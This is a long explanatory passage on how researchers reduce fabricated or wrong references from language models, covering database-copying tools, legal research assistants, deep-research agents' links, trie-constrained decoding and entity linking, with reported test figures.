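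Models seldom chose an entirely wrong paper, because each request contained the exact title. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, only 14 took three or more fields from other papers. In one of these, GPT-5 was given the title of a 2016 paper on cancer of the upper urinary tract and returned another paper on the same disease by the same first author in the same year. The journal, volume and page numbers were consistent with each other, so nothing in the entry would have alerted a reader to the error.

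### Letting software copy the record

If a model damages records when it rewrites them, a designer can limit the model to picking a record's identifier and have ordinary software copy that record into the output.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, describes a system of this kind called MCP-DBLP. DBLP is a bibliography of computer science with more than six million publications, and MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A researcher can write a draft with rough notes in place of references, such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and ask the model to complete them. The system then works as follows:

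1. The model interprets the note and searches DBLP, if necessary several times, by title, author, year or venue. The search tolerates small differences in spelling.
2. DBLP returns possible matches, each with a key that identifies its record.
3. The model picks a match and sends its key to the software, together with a short label for use in the draft.
4. The software fetches the record for that key directly from DBLP, changes only the label, and adds the record to a collection. If the key is invalid, it returns an error and the model can try again.
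5. When the model has gone through all the notes, the software writes the collection to a file and tells the model only where the file is.

The model never writes the authors' names, titles and DOIs that appear in the file. It still has to write each key correctly, so Szeider has it send the key right after the search, while the key is still recent in its context. A mistyped key will usually match no record and produce an error, and it does harm only if it happens to belong to another paper.

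For the test, Szeider sampled 104 papers from DBLP and described each one vaguely. One description was "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and another gave only a surname, a year and a few words about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find the papers under three conditions, and Szeider ran the whole test three times. The averages were:

| Result | Web search | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, software copies the entry |
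|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every detail right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, author list cut short | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Right paper, false details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Adding up the rows for the right paper shows that the model identified it 51.3% of the time with web search and about 83% of the time with DBLP, whether the model or software wrote the entry. When the model had the right paper and wrote the entry itself, the entry was perfect in 55% of cases with web search and 56% with DBLP. DBLP therefore helped the model find papers but hardly changed how often it wrote a perfect entry once it had found the paper. When software did the copying, every entry for a right paper was perfect.

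With web search, the model also altered details. For example, it changed the unfamiliar name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers. When it rewrote DBLP records, its only errors were omissions, such as a missing DOI, volume or page numbers. So in this test, searching a clean database prevented false details, and having software copy the records prevented omissions. A larger test might still find that a model occasionally alters a database record.

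The conditions favoured DBLP. All 104 papers came from it, so its coverage was complete, but someone looking for a history book there would find nothing. DBLP also served as the answer key, so a "perfect" entry is one identical to DBLP's own. If DBLP has an author's name wrong, exact copying preserves the mistake.

Copying can't help when the model picks the wrong paper, which happened at a similar rate under all three conditions. Szeider blames the descriptions. For example, "Chaki ieee25" fits several papers in DBLP, and the records can't show which one the writer meant. But when the model searched DBLP, it chose a wrong paper about ten times as often as it returned nothing. Szeider ran the test without a user, so the model couldn't ask for clarification. In ordinary use, it could show the candidates and let the researcher choose. A wrong guess produces a reference whose details are correct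 but belong to another paper, which is harder to notice than a garbled author list.

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes a photonics research assistant that applies a similar rule to whole answers. The assistant drafts an answer with citations, and software then rejects any citation that doesn't match the identifier of a document and passage retrieved during the session. Every claim must also have at least one retrieved passage to support it, or the assistant tries once more or abstains. The rule excludes works that the model remembers or invents, but the assistant can cite only what is in its collection. An automatic crawler fills that collection from journals, patents, preprint servers and Google Scholar, so its standards for admitting works are far looser than a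 library's.

### Repairing a reference afterwards

Rao and Callison-Burch still had the model do the writing but gave it a better record to work from. Their tool, clibib, takes a DOI or similar identifier and returns the details that publishers and databases have registered for it, without using a model. They tried it in two arrangements.

In the first, the model had both clibib and web search. It had to find the paper's DOI or web address, look it up with clibib and write the entry in one session. Only GPT-5 and Claude were used, because Google's interface didn't allow Gemini to use both tools together.

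The second arrangement started from the entries the models had written using web search. Software looked up each paper with clibib and checked that the titles were similar enough. The model, now without search tools, then received its own entry and the registered one. It was told to replace its values with the registered ones if both entries described the same paper, and otherwise to leave its entry alone.

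| | Web search only | clibib during the search | Separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fields right | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fields right | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fields right | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |
| Correct fields that became wrong | – | 4.8% | 0.8% |

With a separate revision step, the share of entries correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3% across the three models. Rao and Callison-Burch think separation helped because comparing two entries is a narrow task, while the first arrangement made the model search, judge the results and write all at once. The model also wrote a whole new entry in the first arrangement, so it could introduce errors into details it had previously got right, while in the revision it only had to leave them unchanged.

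The comparison isn't quite fair, however. For the revision, the software looked up each paper using the address, DOI or title stored in the test data, so it started with the right paper. In the first arrangement, the model had to find the identifier itself. The revision's advantage is clearest in fields that GPT-5 had taken from a different paper, where the first arrangement corrected 15.1% and the revision 57.1%. A researcher who doesn't already have the DOI should expect a smaller improvement than the headline figures show.

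A model sometimes failed to use the registered details even when it had them. Claude filled in only 32.2% of its missing fields during the revision, compared with 42.6% when it used clibib during the search. Once a program has established that two entries describe the same paper, it could replace the fields itself, as MCP-DBLP does, so that the model couldn't leave anything out.

Neither arrangement can repair an entry if the lookup finds no record. In the first arrangement, 11.1% of lookups failed. The rate was 2.8% in quantum computing and 18.2% in AI, where many workshop papers and preprints have no registered DOI. Lookups also failed more often for recent papers, which are the ones models handle worst.

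### Training a model to find the right paper

Copying can remove nearly all errors in the details, so most remaining errors come from finding and choosing the paper. Training can improve both steps. *ATTRICITE*, the small model rewarded only for choosing the right paper, is a version of the open-weight Qwen3-4B. It can take up to five actions for each passage, such as searching Semantic Scholar, inspecting a result and making its final selection. It can't invent a paper because it has to choose from its search results.

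The developers trained it on just 350 passages and tested it on 299 from papers published in 2025. They also recorded whether the right paper ever appeared in the search results:

| Model | Right paper appeared in the results | Model chose it when it appeared | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| ATTRICITE | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

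The last column is the product of the other two. Most of the improvement came from better searching, and searching is still the main weakness. For about 32% of the passages, ATTRICITE's searches never found the right paper, while for about 8% they found it but ATTRICITE did not choose it. The training also raised accuracy on biomedical passages from 42.9% to 54.1%, although all the training passages came from computer science. A larger open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% on the main test without this training.

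One feature of the test raises the scores and another lowers them. The developers kept only passages whose cited paper appeared in the top 20 results for a simple query made from the passage's own words, which removed the hardest searches. Several papers might support the same sentence, but only the one the original author cited counted as correct, so ATTRICITE would score nothing for choosing another good one.

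The reward also gave the model no reason to leave the selection blank when no paper fitted. A wrong selection and no selection both earned zero, so guessing could only raise the score, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. A system that always selects a real paper needs a way to report no match at least as much as one that can invent papers, because its mistakes look more convincing.

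### Legal research tools

In an early example from law, retrieval delivered less than its vendors promised. By early 2024, the companies behind LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main American legal databases, were selling assistants that searched those databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

Magesh and colleagues tested this claim between March and May 2024 with 202 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and from Ask Practical Law AI, a product of Westlaw's parent company, contained what they call a hallucination. So did a third of the answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports a rate of 43% for GPT-4, which answered the same questions without a database.

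The range of 17% to 33% is the share of answers that Magesh and colleagues counted as hallucinated, though people often quote it as the share of invented cases. An answer counted if it contained any false statement or cited a source for something the source did not support. Many of these answers linked to real cases. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had decided. Longer answers also had more chances to fail, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

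When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. A search engine can nearly always return something that resembles the query, and here it matched the name Luther. The system should have found that no such judge was in the register, but it gave the closest match as its answer. Checking that the cited case existed would not have caught the error.

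A tool can also make fewer errors by answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, and it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. It answered only 19% accurately, so nearly half of its full answers were wrong.

These results describe products from 2024, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution. Vals AI's newer test, *VLAIR*, used answers collected in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions. The answers came from three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and practising lawyers who did not use generative AI. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources, probably because they search curated legal databases. Overall,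 the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

Graders gave partial credit and marked answers down for being incomplete, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained a hallucination. The test therefore can't show how far the 2024 rates have fallen. It also provides little evidence about the products that Magesh and colleagues examined. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing.

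In another kind of retrieval failure, ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law but then answered from memory. Some of these answers earned partial credit. A lawyer may find such an answer useful as a lead, but it has no more support than a closed-book one.

### Agents that cite web pages

Research agents, which AI companies often sell as "deep research", search many times to answer one question and then write a long report with links. A web address is a kind of identifier, but no register guarantees what it leads to. A model can write an address token by token, just as it writes a title, so it can invent one.

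In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Eric Wong and Callison-Burch checked the links that ten search-enabled systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% did not work. To tell invented addresses from pages that had since disappeared, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They classed dead links with no archived copy as invented, and these made up between 3% and 13% of all links. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so some of these pages may once have existed.

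Of the two research agents in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3% were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41 per question, of which 3.5% were apparently invented, although 10.1% did not work. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't see inside either system. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

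Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the team gave three newer models a tool for testing links as they wrote, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it dropped from 16.0% to 0.6%. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept giving addresses already flagged as bad, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. Software that blocked flagged addresses would not depend on the model to leave them out.

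A link can work without supporting the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had no dead links, yet the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

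The method probably makes support look somewhat worse than it is. If a paragraph had one link at the end, the software treated it as the source for every preceding sentence without its own link. A language model judged whether the sources supported the claims, and uncertain cases counted as unsupported. But the gap between relevance and support is large, and these choices are unlikely to explain all of it. Most of the references in these reports are real and relevant, yet many do not support the claims they are cited for.

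Onweller and colleagues found that two models supported a smaller share of their claims when allowed to make more tool calls, such as searches and page visits. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and were still relevant. The researchers think a model with a great many pages in its context mixes up which fact came from which page, but they did not test this directly. A longer report may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

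Some agents divide the work in ways that create more room for confusion. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines one in which a planner outlines the report, several researchers (each a separate run of a model) write one-page notes, and a writer turns the notes into the final text. The writer also receives a numbered list of every web address the researchers verified, which makes it easy to cite only real pages. But the writer works mostly from the notes, and each note numbers its sources separately, so source 4 in one note may be a different page from source 4 in another. If the writer mixes up the numbers, it cites a real, verified page that has nothing to do with the sentence.

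Benchmarks for these agents test only some of the steps in citing a source. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), none yet traces a claim through its citation to the exact passage and then checks whether the source is reliable. An agent could therefore copy an address perfectly, represent the page fairly, and pass every existing test while citing one of the fake SSRN papers with six invented authors.

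## Restricting output to names on a list

An agent given a perfect record can still write a title that isn't in any register, because the model can pick any token in its vocabulary at each step. In constrained decoding, software works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a permitted output, such as a title in a register, and blocks the rest.

### Following a trie

To find the permitted tokens quickly, the software stores the list as a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share one path until they differ. Suppose a very small register contains three titles, two of them by Kellner:

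- Seed banks of alpine meadows
- Seed dispersal by ants in alpine meadows
- Seed dispersal by ants in lowland forest

The path starts at "Seed" and splits into "banks" and "dispersal". The "dispersal" branch splits again after "in". At each point the software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the rest:

new probability of a permitted token = the model's probability for that token ÷ the total of its probabilities for all permitted tokens

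The table follows a model through this trie, with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token:

| Written so far | Model's own probabilities | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Ants 0.50, Seed 0.40, other words 0.10 | Seed 100% |
| Seed | dispersal 0.60, carriers 0.30, banks 0.10 | dispersal 86%, banks 14% |
| Seed dispersal by ants in | alpine 0.60, mountain 0.25, lowland 0.15 | alpine 80%, lowland 20% |
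| Seed dispersal by ants in alpine | meadows 0.70, grassland 0.30 | meadows 100% |

After "meadows", the only permitted token is the one that ends the title.

Restricting output to a list guarantees that every string the model completes is on the list, however weak the model is and whatever the user asks. But the model has to reach the end of a string. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that under some rules a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, without breaking them. A finite list avoids this problem if the software allows enough tokens for the longest title.

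Restricting output to a list guarantees only that the exact text of a name or title appears on the list. If the list contains one of the fake SSRN papers, the model can cite it. If the software checks titles against one list and authors against another, the model can combine a real title with real people who did not write it. A designer can prevent such mismatches by making each entry a whole reference, or by having the model write only an identifier and letting software copy the record.

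### Wikipedia titles

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced this way of choosing names with a system called GENRE. GENRE reads a passage with one name marked in it and writes the title of the Wikipedia article about that person or thing. Wikipedia suits the method because each article has a unique title. If two subjects share a name, editors add a description in parentheses, much as cataloguers do with headings.

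The trie held about six million titles and took up about 600 megabytes. Scoring every title for every passage would be too slow, so GENRE uses beam search, which keeps the most probable partial titles, typically ten, and extends each by one token at a time. As *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (2021) explains, beam search looks only one step ahead, so it needs the trie to show which next tokens can still lead to a real title.

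Across six sets of test passages, GENRE's average F1 score was 79.6 out of 100 with no constraint, 85.1 when restricted to Wikipedia titles, and 88.8 when restricted to a shortlist of candidates for each name. F1 combines how many of the answers are right with how many of the names the system resolves. The constraint improved accuracy as well as validity, presumably because it turned some near misses into the correct title.

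General-purpose language models can generate titles under a trie constraint without special training. In *Generative Retrieval with Large Language Models*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama models to name the Wikipedia article that would answer a question, using a trie to restrict the output to existing titles. They then asked for a supporting passage, using an index to restrict it to text from the chosen articles, so both the title and the quotation had to exist.

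The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 always answered with a real Wikipedia title, but how often the title was the right one depended heavily on the task. The model scored 83.7% on a set of claims to fact-check, 57.8% on a set of factual questions and 15.0% on questions that call for long explanations.

### Lists of thousands or millions

Following a trie is slow on the chips that run large models, because the software has to jump between scattered places in memory. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) describes STATIC, a method that solved this for YouTube. YouTube had a recommendation model that could suggest any of at least 100 million videos, and wanted one feed to show only the about 20 million from the previous seven days.

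STATIC numbers every branching point in the trie and stores the permitted continuations of each point side by side, so the chip can read them all at once. This added 0.033 milliseconds to each step, or 0.25% of the model's running time, compared with 31.3 milliseconds for an ordinary trie on a separate processor. Every video the model suggested met the seven-day rule, and views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%.

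The team also tried a compressed list that stores a short fingerprint of each permitted beginning. It wrongly accepted 2.1% of forbidden beginnings, because different strings can have the same fingerprint. That might be tolerable for a recommendation feed, but anyone using the list for a register could no longer promise that every title is real.

YouTube's model writes codes instead of names. Each video has a sequence of eight numbers, and similar videos share the first few. The model has to learn what these codes mean during training, so it has difficulty with new items. In a separate test on Amazon products that a model had not seen in training, the model never ranked the right new product first without a constraint. When new products made up 2% of the catalogue, restricting the model to them put the right one first in between 1.2% and 4.4% of cases, which was better than guessing.

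Preparing the list can also take a long time. A model's vocabulary may contain more than 200,000 tokens, many of them several letters long, and the software has to determine which ones fit at each point in the trie. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) gives the example of a list with the entries "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The token "medical" fits at the start, and after it "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec" each lead to one entry.

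Their method, the trie automaton, finds all these fits in one pass through the trie before the model starts writing. With one widely used open-weight model, this took 40 milliseconds for a list of 10,000 entries and 67 milliseconds for 100,000. Looking up the permitted tokens then took less than a millionth of a second per step, regardless of the list's length.

Commercial interfaces accept much shorter lists. Xu and Bouyarmane, citing documentation they consulted in early 2026, report that OpenAI allowed 1,000 values and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. They estimate that Anthropic's 180-second limit on preparing a list restricts it to a few hundred values. Developers can't add a trie of their own to these models, because the blocking has to happen inside the system that runs the model. To use a large register, they would have to search it first and restrict the model to a shortlist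 of results.

### Valid answers and right answers

Xu and Bouyarmane also tested whether the constraint makes models more accurate. The models sorted short texts, such as bank customers' questions, into 42 to 150 categories. Every constrained answer was a valid category. A constrained method was the most accurate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and test.

That count includes two ways of prompting, since the models could either answer at once or write out their reasoning first. When the models answered at once, under identical prompts, the constraint sometimes reduced accuracy:

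| Model | Test | Right without constraint | Right with trie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Banking77 | 4.8% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | TREC | 23.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemma3 12B | CLINC150 | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | CLINC150 | 72.4% | 63.0% |

The smallest model gained the most. Without the constraint, only 6.6% of its answers to the bank questions were valid categories. Gemma3 already gave a valid answer 99.6% of the time, so it had little to gain.

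These lists are tiny compared with a bibliography. A harder test used the 2026 edition of the American diagnosis codes, which has 74,719 entries. The standard method timed out while preparing the list. The trie automaton handled it and produced only genuine codes, but none was correct. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute the errors to the model, which had not learned the codes well enough to select the right ones.

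da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, applied the technique to scientific literature. Their system takes one paper and finds others related to it among 11,359 papers on language processing. A language model first summarised each paper's problems, methods, results and contributions as short phrases. GRAFT, which is built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then writes phrases of this kind under a trie, and each phrase leads back to a paper in the collection.

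Every phrase GRAFT completes belongs to a real paper, but the paper may have nothing to do with the query. The team therefore built a map of related papers from shared citations and similar phrases, and dropped results that the map did not support. With this filter, the share of related papers in the top 20 results rose from 28.4% to 32.2%.

The model may also never choose a paper that is on the list. In the first version of the training data, 16% of the papers never appeared as an answer. The trie permitted them, but the model never learned to write their phrases. After the team added examples for all of them, the share of related papers found reached 32.6%. Searching the map directly found 35.7%, but for 500 papers from outside the collection, GRAFT did better, with 54.8% against 50.1%.

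GRAFT needs retraining before it can return a newly published paper, whereas De Cao and colleagues could add an entity to GENRE just by putting its title on the list. This is probably because GENRE's strings are more predictable. A Wikipedia title often repeats the name in the passage, so GENRE can write a title it has never seen, but a query to GRAFT doesn't contain the exact phrase that stands for a new paper. A register of titles falls between the two. Adding a title to the list may be enough if the user has given most of it, but if the user has described only the topic, the model must also have learned about the paper.

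### How blocking distorts the choice

Blocking tokens one step at a time also changes which real title the model outputs. Suppose a register contains "Sparse Coding", "Deep Learning for Images" and "Deep Learning for Speech", and a model gives "Sparse Coding" and "Deep Learning for" a probability of 0.5 each. After "Deep Learning for", it gives "Images" 0.05, "Speech" 0.05 and "Proteins" 0.90, but no work called "Deep Learning for Proteins" exists.

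| Title | Model's own probability | Share among the real titles | Probability with stepwise blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Coding | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |
| Deep Learning for Images | 2.5% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Deep Learning for Speech | 2.5% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Deep Learning for Proteins (not real) | 45% | – | 0% |

The third column shows the model's probabilities if the invented title is ruled out and the real titles keep the same proportions to one another. The three real titles together have 55% of the original probability. "Deep Learning for Images" has 2.5 of those 55 points, so its probability in the third column is 4.5%.

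Stepwise blocking gives that title 25%. The software allows "Deep Learning for" at the first step because two real titles begin that way, and the model takes this path half the time. The software then blocks "Proteins" and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which raises "Images" and "Speech" from 0.05 to 0.5 each. The invented title's 45% is therefore split between the two real titles that share its opening words, although most of it should have gone to "Sparse Coding".

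Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the same thing in real code. They asked a model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The model gave the highest probability, 57.44%, to "matrix_rank", a function that no longer exists. The correct current name, "linalg.matrix_rank", came second at 19.21%. "matrix_power", which does something different, got only 0.20%.

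With blocking, "matrix_power" became the most likely name, at 57.70%. The software allowed "matrix" because several current functions begin with it, but then blocked "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. The model had to continue from "matrix", so it could no longer produce the correct name, which begins with "linalg".

A better model would not necessarily avoid the problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, imagine one that knows exactly how relevant every possible document is to a query. It then has to work with a smaller collection, which contains each document with probability p. They prove that even this model gets the probabilities of the next token wrong, by at least about:

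0.05 × A/p

The error is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A measures how concentrated the relevance is. It is close to 1 if, after a given first token, nearly all the probability belongs to a single document, and close to 0 if many documents share it. The error is therefore largest when the collection is a small part of what the model could write and the model's probability is concentrated on few documents. Both are likely when a user wants one particular obscure work.

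The bound assumes a very large vocabulary and a collection chosen at random, and real registers are not random. Developers may also avoid the error by training the model on the list they later enforce, because the model can then learn which beginnings lead to real titles. A general-purpose chatbot that has to follow somebody else's register has not had that training.

Wu and colleagues also examined beam search separately from the constraint. They prove that in some cases it finds the most relevant document but loses most of the others. Beam search ranks partial strings by their total probability, so a beginning shared by many weak candidates can displace one that leads to a single good candidate. This matters most when a user asks for several sources.

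### Correcting the distortion

GENRE partly avoids the distortion by blocking forbidden tokens without rescaling the model's other probabilities, then ranking whole titles by the product of their token probabilities. In the example, "Sparse Coding" keeps its 0.5 and "Deep Learning for Images" scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the ranking is right. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions and found this one more effective. It takes no extra computation, but it works only if beam search keeps the right title. A search that keeps ten candidates would drop "Sparse Coding" if ten other beginnings scored higher, even if most of their continuations were invented titles.

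When the list is short, software can have the model score every title in full and compare the results, which removes the distortion. De Cao and colleagues ruled this out for six million titles, but it is practical for twenty search results.

Another exact method is to let the model write freely, discard any title that is not on the list and try again. In the example, 45% of attempts would fail, so the model would need 1.8 attempts on average. For an obscure work, nearly every title the model writes may be invented, so it could need hundreds of attempts.

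Li and colleagues save some of that effort by going back only when necessary. Once their software finds that "matrix_rank" is forbidden, it corrects the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of just under 1% and otherwise starts again with another token. Li and colleagues prove that this restores the model's original relative probabilities among the outputs explored so far.

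They tested it on 419 functions from another library, TensorFlow, whose names had become longer in a new version. DeepSeek Coder's first answer was right 11.0% of the time with ordinary blocking and 50.6% with backtracking. In code from real projects, Qwen2.5 Coder improved from 35.6% to 49.3%. The models could often produce the right name but had started down the wrong branch.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at each step, the software should ideally multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would complete a permitted output after writing that token. That chance is 0.10 after "Deep Learning for" and 1 after "Sparse Coding". The products are 0.05 and 0.5, which rescale to 9.1% and 90.9%. "Images" then gets half of the 9.1%, which is the correct 4.5%.

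Computing this chance exactly is usually impossible, because it means adding up every way the model might continue. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to estimate it from 1,000 samples of the model's unconstrained writing. Their method, SHIM, came four to five times closer to the correct probabilities than ordinary blocking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long. A method that corrects itself by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as ordinary blocking. They tested SHIM on formal languages such as database queries, where a few hundred rules cover every case. A register of titles has no such rules, and the estimates would go out of date as it grew.

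Dang and colleagues keep several drafts going at once, copying the more promising ones and dropping the others. They judge the drafts with a second, simpler look-ahead model, which estimates how each is likely to end. With sixteen drafts, this raised accuracy on a test of software commands from 69.7% to about 71.5%. Ordinary blocking made the main model 1.08 times slower per token, and the look-ahead model made it 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on its size.

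For references, the sound method that needs the least computation is probably to search the register first, then have the model score each result in full. All of these corrections restore the model's own ranking of the real titles, even when it ranks the wrong one first.

### When nothing on the list fits

In the ant example, the model's first choice was "Ants", with a probability of 0.50. It may have been about to write "Ants as seed carriers above the tree line", the article that Kellner and Brandt never wrote. Without the constraint, the student would have received a fabricated reference. The constraint forces the model to start with "Seed", and it will then most likely produce the title of the real 2014 article.

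The constraint has corrected the model's mistake if the student wanted the 2014 article. But if the student wanted something that isn't in the register, the constraint has replaced a fabricated reference with a reference to the wrong work. That error is harder to find because the reference will pass every check for existence.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) show such a substitution in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They had models write programs in TypeScript while a checker blocked any code that broke its rules. One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the checker, a model called a function named "isPalindrome" and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The checker could not handle functions defined later in the file, so it blocked the name after "is". The model then completed the name as "isNaN", an existing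 function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program passed the checker but gave wrong answers.

The checker blocked a legitimate function because its rules were incomplete. An incomplete register would block real articles in the same way, because the software can't distinguish an invented title from a real one that nobody has catalogued. One model, writing without constraints, produced 4,231 programs that TypeScript's own compiler accepted, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them. The strongest model in the study solved 82.3% of the problems in one test without the checker and 72.3% with it.

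Biagiola and colleagues then repeated the experiment with TOML, a simple format for settings files, whose rules they could enforce in full. This time the constraint improved results, by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. When they removed some of the rules, results fell by as much as 97%. By analogy, a trie should work well for a complete list, such as the members of a parliament, and badly for an incomplete one, such as regional health reports.

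Adding a no-match outcome to the trie as one more permitted string may not be enough. Suppose the model gives "No entry fits" a probability of 0.02 at the first step, where "Seed" has 0.40. After the software blocks unlisted strings, "Seed" rises to 95% and the no-match outcome to only 5%. Models rarely write such a phrase in place of a title, so they would need training or clear instructions to choose it when they should. The software would also have to offer it at every branching point, since a model that has already written "Deep Learning for" can't return to the start.

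The division in the formula also hides a useful warning. Before the division, the permitted words at the first step had only 40% of the probability between them. Afterwards, "Seed" has 100%, so the output looks the same as if the model had been certain. Software could record how much probability it blocked and return "no match" when the amount is high.

A single step would be a poor basis for that decision. In the PyTorch case, the software blocked 99.59% of the probability at one step, although the right function was available under a name that began differently. The total probability that the model gives to all the titles on the list is a more reliable measure. In the "Deep Learning" example, it is 55%. A low total would mean that most of the probability was on text outside the list. That text could be an invention or a real work missing from the register, but "no entry in the register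 fits" would be correct in either case.

The GENRE paper defines the task so that a system can answer that the knowledge base has no matching entry. However, the standard score it reports counts only names that do have an entry, so learning when to decline does not improve a system's score.

### Names in ordinary sentences

Constrained decoding works where the position of a name is known in advance, such as a "title" field in a form or the answer to a multiple-choice question. In ordinary prose, a name can begin at any word. If the model writes "as Kellner and Brandt showed in 2016", no trie is active, so nothing prevents the model from inventing those names. Xu and Bouyarmane's models could reason freely before giving a constrained answer, so their reasoning could contain any name.

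De Cao and colleagues extended GENRE to find names in running text. The model copies a text token by token, and at any point it can open a bracket to mark the start of a name. After it closes the bracket, the trie restricts its output to Wikipedia titles, and the title it writes becomes the link. Given the sentence "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", it marks "Leonardo" and links it to the article on Leonardo da Vinci.

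The trie controls only the link and leaves the words inside the brackets unchanged, so an invented author would remain in the text, perhaps linked to a real person with a similar name. If the model doesn't open a bracket before a name, that name gets no link. GENRE did poorly on two test sets that also required links for pronouns and common nouns, which it had not learned to mark.

A writing assistant could use a similar arrangement for new text. The model would open a marker to cite something, and the trie would restrict its output until the marker closed. Every reference inside a marker would then be on the list, but the model could still name a work outside a marker. The system would need a separate program to search the finished text for those names, and the guarantee would extend only to the ones it found.

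## Telling apart people and works with the same name

A register may contain both the ecologist Marta Kellner and a chemist of the same name, so a program that finds "Kellner" in a finished text has to work out which person the text refers to. Computer scientists call this task entity linking, which means connecting a mention (a name as it appears in a text) to the register entry for the right person, place or work. GENRE did this by generating the entry's title, using a trie (a tree of the allowed titles) to restrict the output to titles in the register. Many newer systems instead search for candidates first and then have a language model choose one.

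### From a name to an entry

Imagine a newspaper article from 2013 with the sentence "M. Kellner and I. Brandt counted ant nests near the tree line last summer." A linking system would take four steps:

1. Find the mention, by marking "M. Kellner" as a person's name.
2. Gather candidates, by searching the register for headings and variant names that fit.
3. Rank the candidates by how well each fits the rest of the text.
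4. Choose the best one, or return a no-match outcome if none fits well enough.

In this invented case, the search finds three candidates:

| Candidate | Years of publications | Field | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Kellner | 2009–2021 | Ants and seed dispersal | Ilse Brandt and others |
| Marta Kellner | 1974–1998 | Industrial catalysts | Other chemists |
| Martin Kellner | 2006–2019 | Insect pests in forests | Nobody called Brandt |

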